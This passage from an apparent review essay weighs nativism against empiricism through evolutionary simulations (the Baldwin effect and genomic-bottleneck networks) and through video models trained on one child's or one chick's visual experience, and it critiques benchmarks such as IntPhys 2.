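Here *k* is the number of guesses the organism needed to find the good arrangement, or 1,000 if it never succeeded. Fitness ranges from 1 for an organism that never finds it to almost 20 for one that finds it immediately.

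The simulation starts with 1,000 organisms, each with 20 genes. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), half the genes at the start are switches, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. An organism sets its switches by guessing. A single wrong gene makes success impossible, and the chance of having none is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so only about three organisms in the first generation can succeed. An organism with ten right genes and ten switches has 1,024 possible settings, and 1,000 random guesses will find the good one 62% of the time. Without switches, an organism would have to be born with the one good combination out of 1,048,576.

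By about the twentieth generation, after 20,000 organisms, or about 2% of the number of possible combinations, the wrong genes had disappeared. Roughly 55% of the genes were then fixed correctly and 45% were still switches, and these proportions did not seem to change afterwards. Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's search never solved the problem. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) describes running the same simulation until the population was genetically uniform. Learning made it about a million times more likely that all 20 genes would end up fixed correctly.

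Learning helps evolution because it makes a partial solution useful. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close. What an organism learns does not enter its genes, but organisms with more correct genes succeed sooner and so have more offspring.

The good arrangement in this simulation never changes, so by Cain's argument from natural selection it should become innate, yet 45% of the genes remained switches. Selection favours built-in knowledge only to the extent that learning is slow or lowers fitness. An organism with only three switches left needs about eight guesses, which lowers its fitness by less than 1%, so selection hardly favours fixing them. This can't be the whole explanation, because an organism with nine switches, the average at the end, still needs about 500 guesses. In a small population, the right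 gene may also die out at some positions by chance.

Hinton and Nowlan admit that their problem is extreme. If real evolution can improve a trait in small steps, each with its own benefit, they think the Baldwin effect is of little interest. They also point out that the organism must be able to tell when it has succeeded. An infant learning about hidden objects could do this by predicting whether a ball will come out from behind a screen and then watching what happens.

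### From natural selection to a gradient

Hinton and Nowlan simulated every organism, which is practical with 20 genes but not with millions of weights. Grimmer derives a shortcut that lets researchers simulate evolution with the tools they already use to train networks.

He describes a genotype as a list of numbers, φ, and a population as a bell curve of genotypes with mean φ(*g*) in generation *g* and variance σ². Selection multiplies the share of each genotype by its fitness, *F*(φ). If the population is narrow, log *F* is close to a straight line across it. Call the slope of that line *s*. Selection then turns the bell curve into this product:

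exp( −(φ − φ(*g*))² / 2σ² ) × exp( *s* × (φ − φ(*g*)) )

Completing the square shows that the product is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved by σ² × *s*. The slope *s* is the gradient of log fitness, written ∇ log *F*, so the mean genotype changes like this:

φ(*g*+1) = φ(*g*) + σ² ∇ log *F*(φ(*g*))

This works like gradient descent, except that the network moves towards higher fitness instead of lower error, and the population's variance replaces the step size η. For example, if the variance is 0.01 and the slope is 3, the mean rises by 0.03 in one generation. A more varied population therefore evolves faster, as the geneticist Ronald Fisher concluded in 1930.

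Mutation complicates this, because it widens the population in every generation, and the argument works only for a narrow one. Grimmer therefore picks a narrow sub-population at random and follows that. Its mean differs slightly from the mean of the whole, which adds a random term, ξ:

φ(*g*+1) = φ(*g*) + σ² ∇ log *F*(φ(*g*)) + ξ(*g*)

The environment also changes between generations, so each step climbs a slightly different slope, much as each training step uses different examples. Engineers call this stochastic gradient ascent. Researchers could recover the behaviour of the full population by running many such lineages and weighting them by fitness.

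### A dangerous childhood

The derivation so far leaves open what fitness is. Grimmer imagines a species of bird whose young face a series of predators. At each attack, a young bird has to identify the predator, and each failure kills it with probability ε. Birds that survive the whole series get one chance to breed. If *f*ₙ is the probability of failing at the *n*th attack, the chance of surviving childhood is the product of all the terms (1 − ε*f*ₙ). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

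log *F* = Σ log(1 − ε *f*ₙ) ≈ −ε Σ *f*ₙ

Fitness therefore depends on the bird's whole learning curve, not only on its final skill. In machine learning, this objective is known as MAML++, the meta-learning variant that Grimmer compared to marks for regular assignments. Engineers introduced it to make training more stable, while Grimmer arrives at it from mutation, selection and the risk of death.

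Suppose that ε, the chance that a failure kills the bird, is 0.05. A bird that fails 40 times before it learns to spot predators has a 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, chance of surviving. One that fails only 10 times has a 60% chance. Both birds may be equally good at spotting predators by the end of childhood, but the faster learner is almost five times as likely to live that long. If birds can breed throughout their lives, early failures are worse than late ones, because they put more future offspring at risk.

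Now suppose parents protect their young so well that ε falls to 0.001. The slow learner then survives 96% of the time and the fast learner 99%. A 3% advantage can still matter over many generations, but it is far weaker than a fivefold one. Grimmer says his model could include a risk-free period in infancy, and human babies have something close to that because adults carry, feed and guard them. Under this model, selection for knowing about objects at birth should be weaker in humans than in animals whose young soon have to look after themselves.

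### A neutral test for nativism

A genotype φ in Grimmer's model sets a network's starting weights and its learning rule. The gradient of log fitness splits into two terms, one that changes φ to improve the starting weights and one that changes φ to improve the learning rule. The outcome is nativist if evolution puts useful information into the starting weights, and empiricist if it produces a learning rule that works well in many domains.

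The two terms don't correspond exactly to the two schools, though. A learning rule can also make some connections hard to change, which would protect innate knowledge from contrary experience. Grimmer counts this as a nativist adaptation. The chicks that resisted evidence against object permanence may have a rule like this. Grimmer expects a mixture in his birds. Evolution might build in edge detection and the separation of foreground from background, because they are useful against every predator, but each generation would still have to learn which predators it faces.

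Grimmer proposes using simulated evolution to test nativism against empiricism. In his view, engineers prejudge the issue in ordinary training when they start with random weights and choose a general learning algorithm, because the resulting network is never compared with a nativist one. He makes a similar complaint about the BabyLM Challenge, whose limit of 100 million words applies to all the data a model receives. He would allow unlimited data across generations and restrict only the data each generation learns from, then test the networks on languages none of them had seen. This is a good proposal, but he has not run the experiment.

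One drawback of his assumptions is that the organisms reproduce asexually, so parents' genes never mix. In MacKay's model, mixing lets selection add information quickly, so an asexual lineage may adapt far too slowly. But mixing can also break up good combinations of genes. In the version of Hinton and Nowlan's simulation without learning, an organism that happened to have all 20 right genes would probably not pass on the full set if it mated with one that didn't.

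Treating the genotype as continuous is another simplification, since DNA changes letter by letter. The derivation also needs fitness to change smoothly with the genotype. In Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning, all genotypes but one have the same fitness, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the lineage could only drift. Assuming a narrow population has a similar effect, because each lineage responds only to the local gradient. Researchers can compensate by running many lineages, but this uses some of the computing time that the shortcut saved.

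The birds also find out the right answer after every attack, which real animals often don't. And the derivation doesn't limit the length of φ, so unless researchers add a limit, the genotype could specify every weight of the newborn network, which no real genome can do.

### Growing a network from a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues built that limit into their simulation with two networks, a large one that did the task and a small one that acted as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a ten-digit binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the large network one connection at a time.

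Their first task was to recognise handwritten digits. In each round, the large network trained on 10,000 images, the small network, acting as the genome, learned to reproduce the resulting weights, and the researchers rebuilt the large network from this imperfect copy. After 500 rounds, a small network with 1,973 numbers could generate a large one with 636,010. The generated network recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% for a fully trained network. When the small network had only 613 numbers, the large network it generated still recognised 79%.

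On a harder task, sorting small colour photographs into ten categories, a newborn network generated from a genome 92 times smaller scored 76%, compared with 89% after full training. The genome gave the network a head start but did not make it a better learner. The network's learning curve began partway along the ordinary curve and followed the same course from there.

When the researchers scrambled the generated weights in the digit experiment, the newborn network's accuracy fell to chance, but it still learned much faster than an ordinary random network. So a genome can speed up learning just by setting the right spread of weights, even if those weights encode no knowledge of digits.

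The bottleneck also affected what carried over to new tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues retrained networks that had learned the photographs on pictures of house numbers. When they passed on only the first layer, the genome-generated version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the trained layer. The last two layers were specific to the photographs and slowed learning. The method failed with simple images, where a network that could recognise digits from the start learned to recognise clothes more slowly than an untrained one.

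A simulated cheetah trained in the ordinary way to run often found odd solutions, such as sliding along on its back. Versions that started from a compressed genome ran normally from the first attempt, and they adapted faster when gravity increased by 50%. The genome seems to have been too small to encode the odd solutions.

This is good evidence that a small genome can hold a lot of ability, but weaker evidence about how evolution would find such a genome. After each round, the researchers copied what the large network had learned back into the small one, so acquired traits were inherited. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic, though they think the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution. Hinton and Nowlan had pointed out that such copying would be difficult for a real animal, because it would have to work backwards from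 its trained brain to the genetic changes that would produce it.

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, avoided this step by adjusting the wiring rules directly. In their model, each neuron expresses a few genes, and the genes determine which neurons connect:

*W* = *X* *O* *X*ᵀ

The table *X* lists how strongly each neuron expresses each gene, *O* lists how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection, and *W* contains the resulting weights. The raised T means the table is turned on its side, so the second *X* describes the receiving neurons. Gradient descent changed *X* and *O*, and the researchers discarded *W* and regenerated it after every step.

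With one gene per neuron, a simple digit recogniser scored nearly 25% at birth. With nine, it scored 93%, matching ordinary training, but the rules for generating its weights took up 90% as much space as the weights themselves. Compression improved greatly when gene expression depended on a neuron's position, fading with distance from a central point, as it often does in growing tissue. A larger network then scored over 90% at birth, using rules that contained less than 0.1% as many numbers as the network had weights. The biological details may not explain much of this improvement, since a generic compression method without them did about as well on that network.

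### Selecting for the ability to learn

Newborns in these digit experiments did well because the researchers optimised their performance at birth. Barabási and colleagues also optimised performance after a little learning. Their outer loop adjusted the wiring rules, and their inner loop trained the network for two steps of gradient descent on one example each of five handwritten characters. The network then classified new examples of the five. Networks grown from rules ten times smaller than the weights reached 90.5%, compared with 89.5% for networks with no compression. With rules a thousand times smaller, they reached 83.2%. The uncompressed networks peaked earlier and then got worse as they overfitted, while the compressed networks did not overfit.

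Midler and Pan Vazquez, in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, separated the two processes more fully, using real populations and random mutations in the outer loop. Each network trained briefly by gradient descent, and the three that scored best afterwards became parents. Their offspring inherited the parents' weights from before training, plus random noise, not their learned weights. Training affected evolution only by determining which networks reproduced, as in the Baldwin effect.

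In one experiment, the networks had to learn facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly and sing. Each generation had 100 networks, and each made 100 passes through the data. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes to get over 99% of the answers right. After 4,000 generations, a newborn network needed 148.

The newborns' error before training stayed flat or rose throughout the 4,000 generations. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, evolved newborns kept the pole up for about five time steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than untrained networks. Yet their choices of which way to push agreed with those of expert networks far more often than chance, so evolution had prepared them to learn the task.

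These results don't show that evolution made the networks better learners in general. The networks evolved on the same facts that they later learned, so their weights may have started close to the solution. The figure of 148 passes had no spread, which suggests that it came from retraining a single evolved network. Evolution also took 40 million passes (100 networks making 100 passes each for 4,000 generations) to save each later learner about 1,450.

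### Training a prior

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tested learning on new problems. They wanted to give a network a prior, meaning a bias toward certain kinds of language structure before it sees the data, so that it could learn a language from few examples.

They wrote a short program that generated 25,000 artificial languages from a few building blocks, such as repetition. One language might contain AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. For each language, they made a temporary copy of the network, trained the copy on up to 200 strings, and tested it on new ones. They then changed the original so that its next copy would learn better. They also added up the errors from every stage of the copy's training, which is the kind of objective that Grimmer later derived from child mortality.

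The network then had to learn 56 new languages. A standard network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples to reach the same level. The gains on real English were smaller. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had said to children, the two networks predicted new sentences almost equally well, though the one with the prior did better when trained on less data and handled deeply nested phrases more accurately. A child who hears 13,000 words a day would hear 8.5 million in less than two years. By contrast, earlier attempts to teach language models with no built-in knowledge of language gave them much more data than children get, and easier tasks, according to *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the 2025 version of the study.

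McCoy and Griffiths also tested ordinary pretraining, the comparison that matters most for the evolution reading. They merged all 25,000 languages into one dataset and trained the same network to predict the next symbol, which worked substantially worse than their method. Their explanation is that pretraining is a form of learning, while their method is a form of learning to learn. Pretraining does change how a network learns later, but only as a by-product.

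This is a serious problem for the idea that pretraining is enough like evolution to produce a good learner, at least for networks of this type and size. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, and the test measured learning through weight changes. Large transformers can learn from their input without changing their weights, so the result doesn't rule out that ordinary pretraining gives them a useful prior. McCoy and Griffiths found their own method less effective in transformers.

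McCoy and Griffiths also object to large language models as models of a child's starting point because no child is born knowing English. Their program fits in a 21-kilobyte file. For human evolution over the last 100,000 years, that is more than Worden's limit of about 500 bytes but well within the 300 kilobytes in the example from Hledík and colleagues. The trained network is much larger than the program, so a real genome would need some way to turn a short description into starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that humans acquired their expectations about language in this way.

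### What makes evolution build knowledge in?

The simulations disagree about what newborns inherit, and much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers measured success:

| Simulation | When performance counted | What the newborn inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Nowlan | During learning, with a reward for speed | About half the solution, and no wrong genes |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | At birth | Most of the ability, but usually no faster learning |
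| Barabási and colleagues, digits | At birth | Most of the ability |
| Barabási and colleagues, characters | After two steps of learning | The ability to learn characters from one example each |
| Midler and Pan Vazquez | After 100 passes through the data | No ability, but much faster learning of the same task |
| McCoy and Griffiths | Throughout learning | Faster learning of new artificial languages |

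In the simulation by Midler and Pan Vazquez, each network could make mistakes without penalty for 100 passes, because only its final score counted. There was therefore no pressure to perform well at birth. In a simple model by Shuvaev and colleagues, by contrast, each mistake lowers an organism's chance of survival. Within several dozen generations, organisms with high innate ability replaced those that had to learn everything. But Shuvaev and colleagues note that the model doesn't explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

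What evolution passes on also depends on how much the environment changes between generations. Grimmer's birds can't inherit knowledge of particular predators, because each generation meets different ones. McCoy and Griffiths changed the language every time, so the network could retain only what the languages had in common. Midler and Pan Vazquez never changed the task, so it's unclear whether their networks inherited a general ability to learn or a hidden head start on that task. A small genome has a similar effect to a changing environment, because it has little room for details that are useful only once.

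Object permanence is useful in every environment and may take little information to encode, so these simulations should build it in. It is less clear how much an animal loses by having to learn it. Infants may need only a few weeks of looking, during which adults keep them safe, and Hinton and Nowlan's result suggests that evolution can leave such knowledge to learning indefinitely. The case for building it in is stronger for chicks, which have to keep track of their mother within days of hatching.

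None of these simulations has evolved knowledge of objects. Their networks recognised digits and photographs, played video games, controlled simulated bodies and learned artificial languages. Grimmer cites a 2026 study in which Wong and colleagues used the Baldwin effect to evolve networks that simulate physical laws, but solving the equations of physics is a different skill from expecting a ball to reappear from behind a screen.

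A suitable experiment would combine these methods, with a small genome and an outer loop that runs over many lifetimes. In each lifetime, a network would watch a limited amount of new video, and the researchers would test it with possible and impossible events at birth and at intervals afterwards. A network that passed at birth would have evolved knowledge of objects, while one that failed at birth but passed after a few hours, far sooner than an ordinary network, would have evolved a way of learning about them.

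The simulation would take a lot of computation, but perhaps not a prohibitive amount. If each lifetime contained 40 hours of video, roughly what a chick sees in four days, and evolution took 4,000 generations of 100 networks, the networks would watch 16 million hours in total. With Grimmer's shortcut, a single lineage would need only 160,000 hours, much less than V-JEPA 2 trained on, though the computer would have to trace the effects of every learning step back to the genome. The early generations would be the hardest. V-JEPA needed a great deal of repetition to learn from a few days' worth of video, so a first-generation network would probably learn almost nothing in 40 hours, and selection would have very little to act on.

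The researchers would also have to decide how harmful each early mistake should be, which could determine the result. If mistakes were harmless, it would be no surprise if a network knew nothing at birth. The researchers would learn more by running the simulation at several levels of danger, then checking whether animals whose young face greater risks know more about objects at birth.

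## What do models trained on the experience of one child or one chick show?

Researchers can test the comparison between pretraining and a child's development without simulating evolution. They can train a network on roughly what one child sees and check whether it learns what the child learns. This is possible because some families have recorded what their children see with head-mounted cameras. The match can be closer with chicks, because researchers control everything the animal sees after it hatches.

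### A child's view through a head camera

Su and colleagues used SAYCam, a collection of video recordings from three children known as S, A and Y. Each child wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of six and 32 months, while crawling, sitting or being held at home. The recordings total 472 hours, or 47 days at ten waking hours a day, and cover only about 3% of each child's waking life during that period.

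The researchers trained a V-JEPA network on this video, with 40 passes through the data instead of the usual 200 because there was so little of it. They then tested it on IntPhys 2 alongside three networks that other groups had trained:

| Network | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Several large collections, 1.73 million hours | 52% |
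| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |

SAYCam is about 0.03% of the size of V-JEPA 2's training set, not the 0.01% given in the paper's abstract. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough for networks of this design to learn intuitive physics. They suggest adding information about the child's own movements.

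The scores are too close together to rank the networks. The test has 506 pairs of clips, and random guessing would score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. Su and colleagues also noticed that the networks' surprise followed almost the same curve for the possible and the impossible clip in a pair, which makes the average very sensitive to noise. Training on the child's video worked about as well as training on a collection 3,700 times larger, but only because no network did well.

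### Where models stand on IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built the *IntPhys 2* benchmark after V-JEPA had nearly solved the original IntPhys. Its clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change direction; otherwise it should roll on. The four clips show both outcomes with and without the brick, so each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A network whose error depends only on how the ball moves would therefore score 50%.

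The scenes are photorealistic, and objects go out of sight behind something or when the camera turns away, often for longer than in earlier tests. V-JEPA scored 98% on the original IntPhys but 54% on this test. V-JEPA 2 reached 57.5%, and the best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 55.6%. People got 96% right.

V-JEPA 2 scores higher here than in the test by Su and colleagues, perhaps because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Twelve independent rounds of guessing on 506 pairs would produce a best score of about 53.6% on average. The runs were not independent, so reporting the best one raises the score by less than that, but V-JEPA's 54% is still hardly evidence of understanding.

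In results from 2026, models still score lower than people. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, showed the clips to four open models that accept both video and text. When asked only whether each event was possible, the models scored 48–50%. Three reached about 54% when the prompt also included descriptions of the scene and physical rules from similar videos. The commercial models that Bordes and colleagues tested have since been replaced, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

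The networks do seem to hold some of the relevant information. One way to look for it is to freeze a network and train a small classifier on its internal representations of labelled clips. Hristov and colleagues got 58% this way with V-JEPA 2, compared with 50% from simple pixel statistics. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used a stronger classifier that could follow changes over time, and a stricter score. A set of four clips counted as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. Their best result, from VideoMAE, was 74% of sets.

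A network can therefore contain information that its surprise scores don't reflect. But these classifiers learned from clips labeled to show which events were impossible, and infants get no such labels. The low surprise scores are a fairer basis for judging what a child could learn by watching, although they may underestimate what the network has learned.

IntPhys 2 was a poor test for models trained on one child's video, because even the model trained on the largest available training set scored barely above chance. When every model fails, the test can't show what the child's video lacks. The original IntPhys would have been more informative, since a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored above 70% on every property that benchmark tests.

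### Learning from pairs of frames

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network that learned much more from head-camera video. The network, called the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), is "zero-shot" because it does tasks without any examples of them. It trains on pairs of frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. It receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the second, about 100 of 1,024 small squares, and fills in the rest.

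The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the few squares from the second show how things have moved. Suppose one square shows that the handle of a mug has shifted to the left. The network can reduce its error by predicting that the whole mug moved and the table didn't, and to do that it has to learn which parts of a scene move together.

After training, the researchers extract information by making a small change to the input and comparing the network's predictions. To follow a point from one frame to the next, they paint a white dot on it in the first frame and subtract:

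Δ = prediction with the dot − prediction without the dot

The point has moved to wherever Δ is largest. To judge depth, they track points from a left-eye image to a right-eye image, since near points shift more than distant ones. To find an object's edges, they move one square of the object by about 30 pixels, hold the corners of the picture still, and measure what else moves in the prediction.

Aw and colleagues trained ZWM on BabyView, 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, and separately on 132 hours from one child aged nine to 30 months. The BabyView version was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. On real videos, it tracked points about as well as programs trained on labelled examples. It found the edges of objects about as well as some of those programs, but not as well as the best one.

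The single-child version did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the child's video only once, in order of age, with clips shuffled within periods of five minutes, 30 minutes or a day. A single pass is closer to an infant's experience than V-JEPA's training, which needed to repeat its 128 hours of video roughly 2,000 times.

ZWM's test of intuitive physics is much easier than IntPhys 2. ZWM's test uses 100 pairs of photographs, taken before and after a hand moves one or two objects on a table. The network receives the first photograph and the hand's new position, and predicts the result. For example, if the hand pushes one object into another, the second should move too. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting photograph, so it only has to be roughly right. ZWM scored close to 100% in almost every category.

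Aw and colleagues warn that the order in which ZWM's abilities appeared partly reflects the difficulty of the tests, and that comparing it with children's development would require matched tests for both. ZWM reached 80% of its eventual improvement in depth after 4.6% of training, in physics after 8.7%, in tracking points after 17.4% and in finding objects after 69.8%. Depth came first even though ZWM's depth judgements depend on tracking points, probably because choosing the farther of two points needs only rough tracking.

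### Why the two studies disagree

Better video alone doesn't explain the difference in results. Aw and colleagues also trained V-JEPA 2 on BabyView, and it did worse than ZWM on their tests, including the one with the hand. With its usual training, V-JEPA 2 scored close to 100% on the hand test but barely beat chance on IntPhys 2. So passing the hand test doesn't show that a network would pass IntPhys 2, and ZWM might fail it too.

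The tests differ mainly in how much memory they require. In IntPhys 2, a network has to keep track of an object that has gone out of sight. ZWM takes in only two frames, so it cannot remember anything earlier. Aw and colleagues considered testing object permanence but decided against it, because a failure might reflect a short memory instead of a poor grasp of physics. The reason is sensible, but the decision leaves untested the ability at the centre of the dispute between nativists and empiricists.

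The studies also trained and tested their models differently. Su and colleagues measured V-JEPA's average surprise over whole clips, while Aw and colleagues built a separate procedure for each task. ZWM's results depended on both its training method and these procedures. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames during training, performance fell on every task. When they kept the original training but replaced the procedures with a simpler comparison of the network's internal features, ZWM did only about as well as other networks that learn without labels. Su and colleagues stopped training after 12,000 steps, partly to avoid overfitting, while ZWM trained for 200,000.

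The two results are therefore compatible. A network can learn about motion, depth and object boundaries from one child's video if researchers train it and use it in suitable ways. Neither study shows that a network can learn object permanence from such video.

### How much is built into ZWM?

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". In their view, only the network's design, its learning rule and the procedures for extracting each kind of information are innate, and everything else comes from experience. They suggest that the procedures might correspond to neural circuits that evolution has wired in, and that such short programs would fit through the genomic bottleneck. They present ZWM as a challenge to strong forms of nativism, which hold that infants start with a lot of knowledge about particular things.

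The challenge is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers built a definition of an object into the procedure for finding objects. The procedure groups together whatever moves when one part moves, which is close to the compact prior about objects that a supporter of core knowledge might propose. ZWM learned from training which parts of a scene move together, but not that this makes them an object. The researchers also fixed the corners of the picture to indicate to the network that the camera was still. This is reasonable because, as Aw and colleagues point out, animals can sense whether their own heads are moving.

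If the procedures are innate, ZWM supports a compromise in which evolution supplies a few rules about objects and children learn the rest from experience. Aw and colleagues leave open the possibility that children learn the procedures too. That would support empiricism more strongly, but they have not shown how children could learn them.

### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Head-camera video covers a small part of a child's life, but a chick's visual world can be simple enough to reproduce almost completely. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier experiment by psychologist Justin Wood, whose laboratory also ran the object-permanence study. Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone for a week with a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through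 60 degrees. In the second week, he showed each chick its familiar object beside an unfamiliar one, from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks recognised their object from all 12.

Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a virtual agent around it to record what a chick might see. They trained networks on these images and froze the weights. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects in images from 11 ranges of viewpoint and tested it on the twelfth. Average scores for the five learning methods ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

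Some of this ability came from the networks' design. The networks in the table below are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters all over an image. This builds in an assumption about how images are organised.

| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive views | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
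| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The deepest network could do most of the task before any training, and learning added little. The shallower ones started out worse but ended up about as good or better. Transformers, which have much less built-in structure specific to images, also learned the task. The networks that learned from successive views tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

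The amount of training was also realistic. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick sees about three million images in its first week, assuming each image lasts a tenth of a second and the chick sleeps half the time. Their largest training set had 80,000 images, and 100 passes through it make eight million, less than three times the chick's total. This is a much closer match than V-JEPA's thirty years of video.

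The classifier needed labels, which chicks don't get, so Pandey and colleagues also ran a version without them. They trained a network only on the familiar object, then had it reconstruct images of both the familiar object and the unfamiliar one. In most designs its error was larger for the unfamiliar object, as expected if the network recognised the familiar one.

Wood originally concluded that newborn brains have an innate ability to recognise objects from any angle. Pandey and colleagues, who include Wood, now say that newborn brains instead have a general ability to learn from how views change over time. Their networks make the original conclusion unnecessary but do not disprove it, and the researchers acknowledge that the chicks and networks could be solving the task in different ways.

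### The chicks that kept object permanence

Recognising a visible object requires no memory of hidden ones, so these networks do not explain how chicks behaved when Wood and colleagues tested them for object permanence. Some of the chicks had only ever seen objects go behind one screen and come out from behind the other, yet they waited by the screen where the object had disappeared. These impossible events were as predictable as normal ones, so a learner that only absorbed the patterns in its experience should have gone to the other screen.

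Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and withstands contrary evidence. The experiment supports the claim about contrary evidence only if the chicks were tracking a hidden object. A chick that went to where it last saw its companion would have behaved the same way. The harder test, in which a screen carries the object away, can distinguish between these explanations, but the chicks with contrary experience did not take it.

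The claim that object permanence develops before hatching also goes slightly further than the data. Every chick had spent four days watching an object move smoothly before its first test, and Wood and colleagues themselves say that such experience is essential for developing object permanence. The result is still striking, because chicks that had never seen an object hidden showed object permanence.

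Wood and colleagues suggest that waves of activity in the retina before hatching could prepare a brain for this, together with a learning rule that strengthens a connection between neurons when one fires just before the other. Such a rule favours things that continue over time.

### What would a success or a failure show?

Video of a child's experience starts too late to test how infants learn about hidden objects. SAYCam begins at six months and the single-child part of BabyView at nine months, but infants pass looking-time tests of object permanence well before that. The recorded child therefore already knew that hidden objects still exist and could use that knowledge to decide where to turn next. A network that learned object permanence from this video might be benefiting from the child's knowledge.

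If a network learned object permanence from video of one infant's first ten weeks, without thousands of repetitions, that would refute the claim that infants can't learn it in the time they have. Nativists would lose one of their better arguments, though infants might still be born with the ability.

A failure would be harder to interpret. The video might be too short or too blurred by the child's movements, the learning method might be wrong, or the test might require more memory than the network has. The random starting weights might also be the problem, since they are a poor stand-in for a newborn brain.

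To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could build virtual copies of the chick chambers that Wood and colleagues used, one with a normal world and one with an impossible world, and train two kinds of network in each. One kind would start with random weights, and the other would first train on simulated retinal waves, as Pandey and colleagues suggest for future work. Both would need enough memory to follow an object behind a screen.

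In the impossible world, the network with random weights would probably learn to predict that the object is behind the opposite screen, because it always appeared there. If the other network, like the chicks, did not learn this, prenatal activity and general learning might be enough to explain object permanence. If it did, the chicks must have something that neither network has, which could be an innate expectation about objects or a critical period. Adding a critical period to the network would be an easy way to test between these two explanations.

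## Does the distinction between innate and learned still hold?

A network trained on simulated retinal waves would learn something before it saw an object. If it then kept track of hidden objects as persistently as the chicks did, a nativist could say the ability was there before the network saw the world, and an empiricist could reply that a general learning method had produced it. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that the distinction between innate and learned no longer means much. Others reach that conclusion because evolution and learning seem to be the same kind of process at different speeds, or because genes and environment act together in every trait. These arguments need separate answers, partly because they concern different meanings of "innate".

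### What "innate" has meant

Scientists have never agreed on a definition of "innate", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). In 1895 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan complained that his colleagues could not agree whether instincts were conscious, or whether humans had fewer of them than other animals or more. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, relied on four signs that a behaviour was innate: it had a constant form, occurred throughout the species, developed in animals raised alone, and appeared complete in animals that had never practised it. Marcus cites a 2006 count by Mameli and Bateson of more than two dozen senses of the word, from "universal" to "biological".

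The many senses of "innate" do harm mainly when people mix them up. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 2002 that the word bundles several ideas together, and *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* describes how people infer that a trait is innate because it is an adaptation, and then that it develops without learning because it is innate. Zebra finches are a counterexample. Natural selection shaped the males to sing, yet a young male has to learn his song, and Hernandez-Garcia notes that he relies partly on feedback from an adult female.

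*Innateness* points out that psychologists contrast "innate" with "learned", while biologists contrast it with "acquired". A scar is acquired but not learned, and the same would be true of a language someone got from a pill.

Several stricter definitions avoid the slide:

- Marcus means "acquired independently of learning". The philosopher Richard Samuels holds a related view, that a mental trait is innate if psychology has no account of how the individual acquired it and the explanation has to come from biology. He adds that the trait must appear in the normal course of development, which excludes the pill.
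- Spelke requires only that a system be working at the first relevant encounters.
- *Conceived This Way*, a 2018 philosophy paper, makes innateness a matter of degree. *Conceived This Way* (2018) treats a trait as innate to the extent that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it, and as acquired to the extent that outside factors do.

These definitions give the same answer in most ordinary cases, such as a spider's web or a person's native language, but conflicting answers for retinal waves and copied weights.

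### Is evolution slow learning?

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, compare evolution with what they call direct fit. A direct-fit system adjusts a huge number of parameters to a huge number of examples, without working out the rules that produced them. As an illustration, they trained a network of about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a wave-shaped curve, with horizontal positions between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points within that range about as well as the true formula would, but its predictions outside the range were useless.

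They then gave the same network 30,000 points between −15 and 15 from a curve that followed no simple formula beyond the middle section. It predicted new points well across the whole range. Hasson and colleagues think that brains predict in the same way, because experience covers the world so densely that nearly every new situation falls among old ones.

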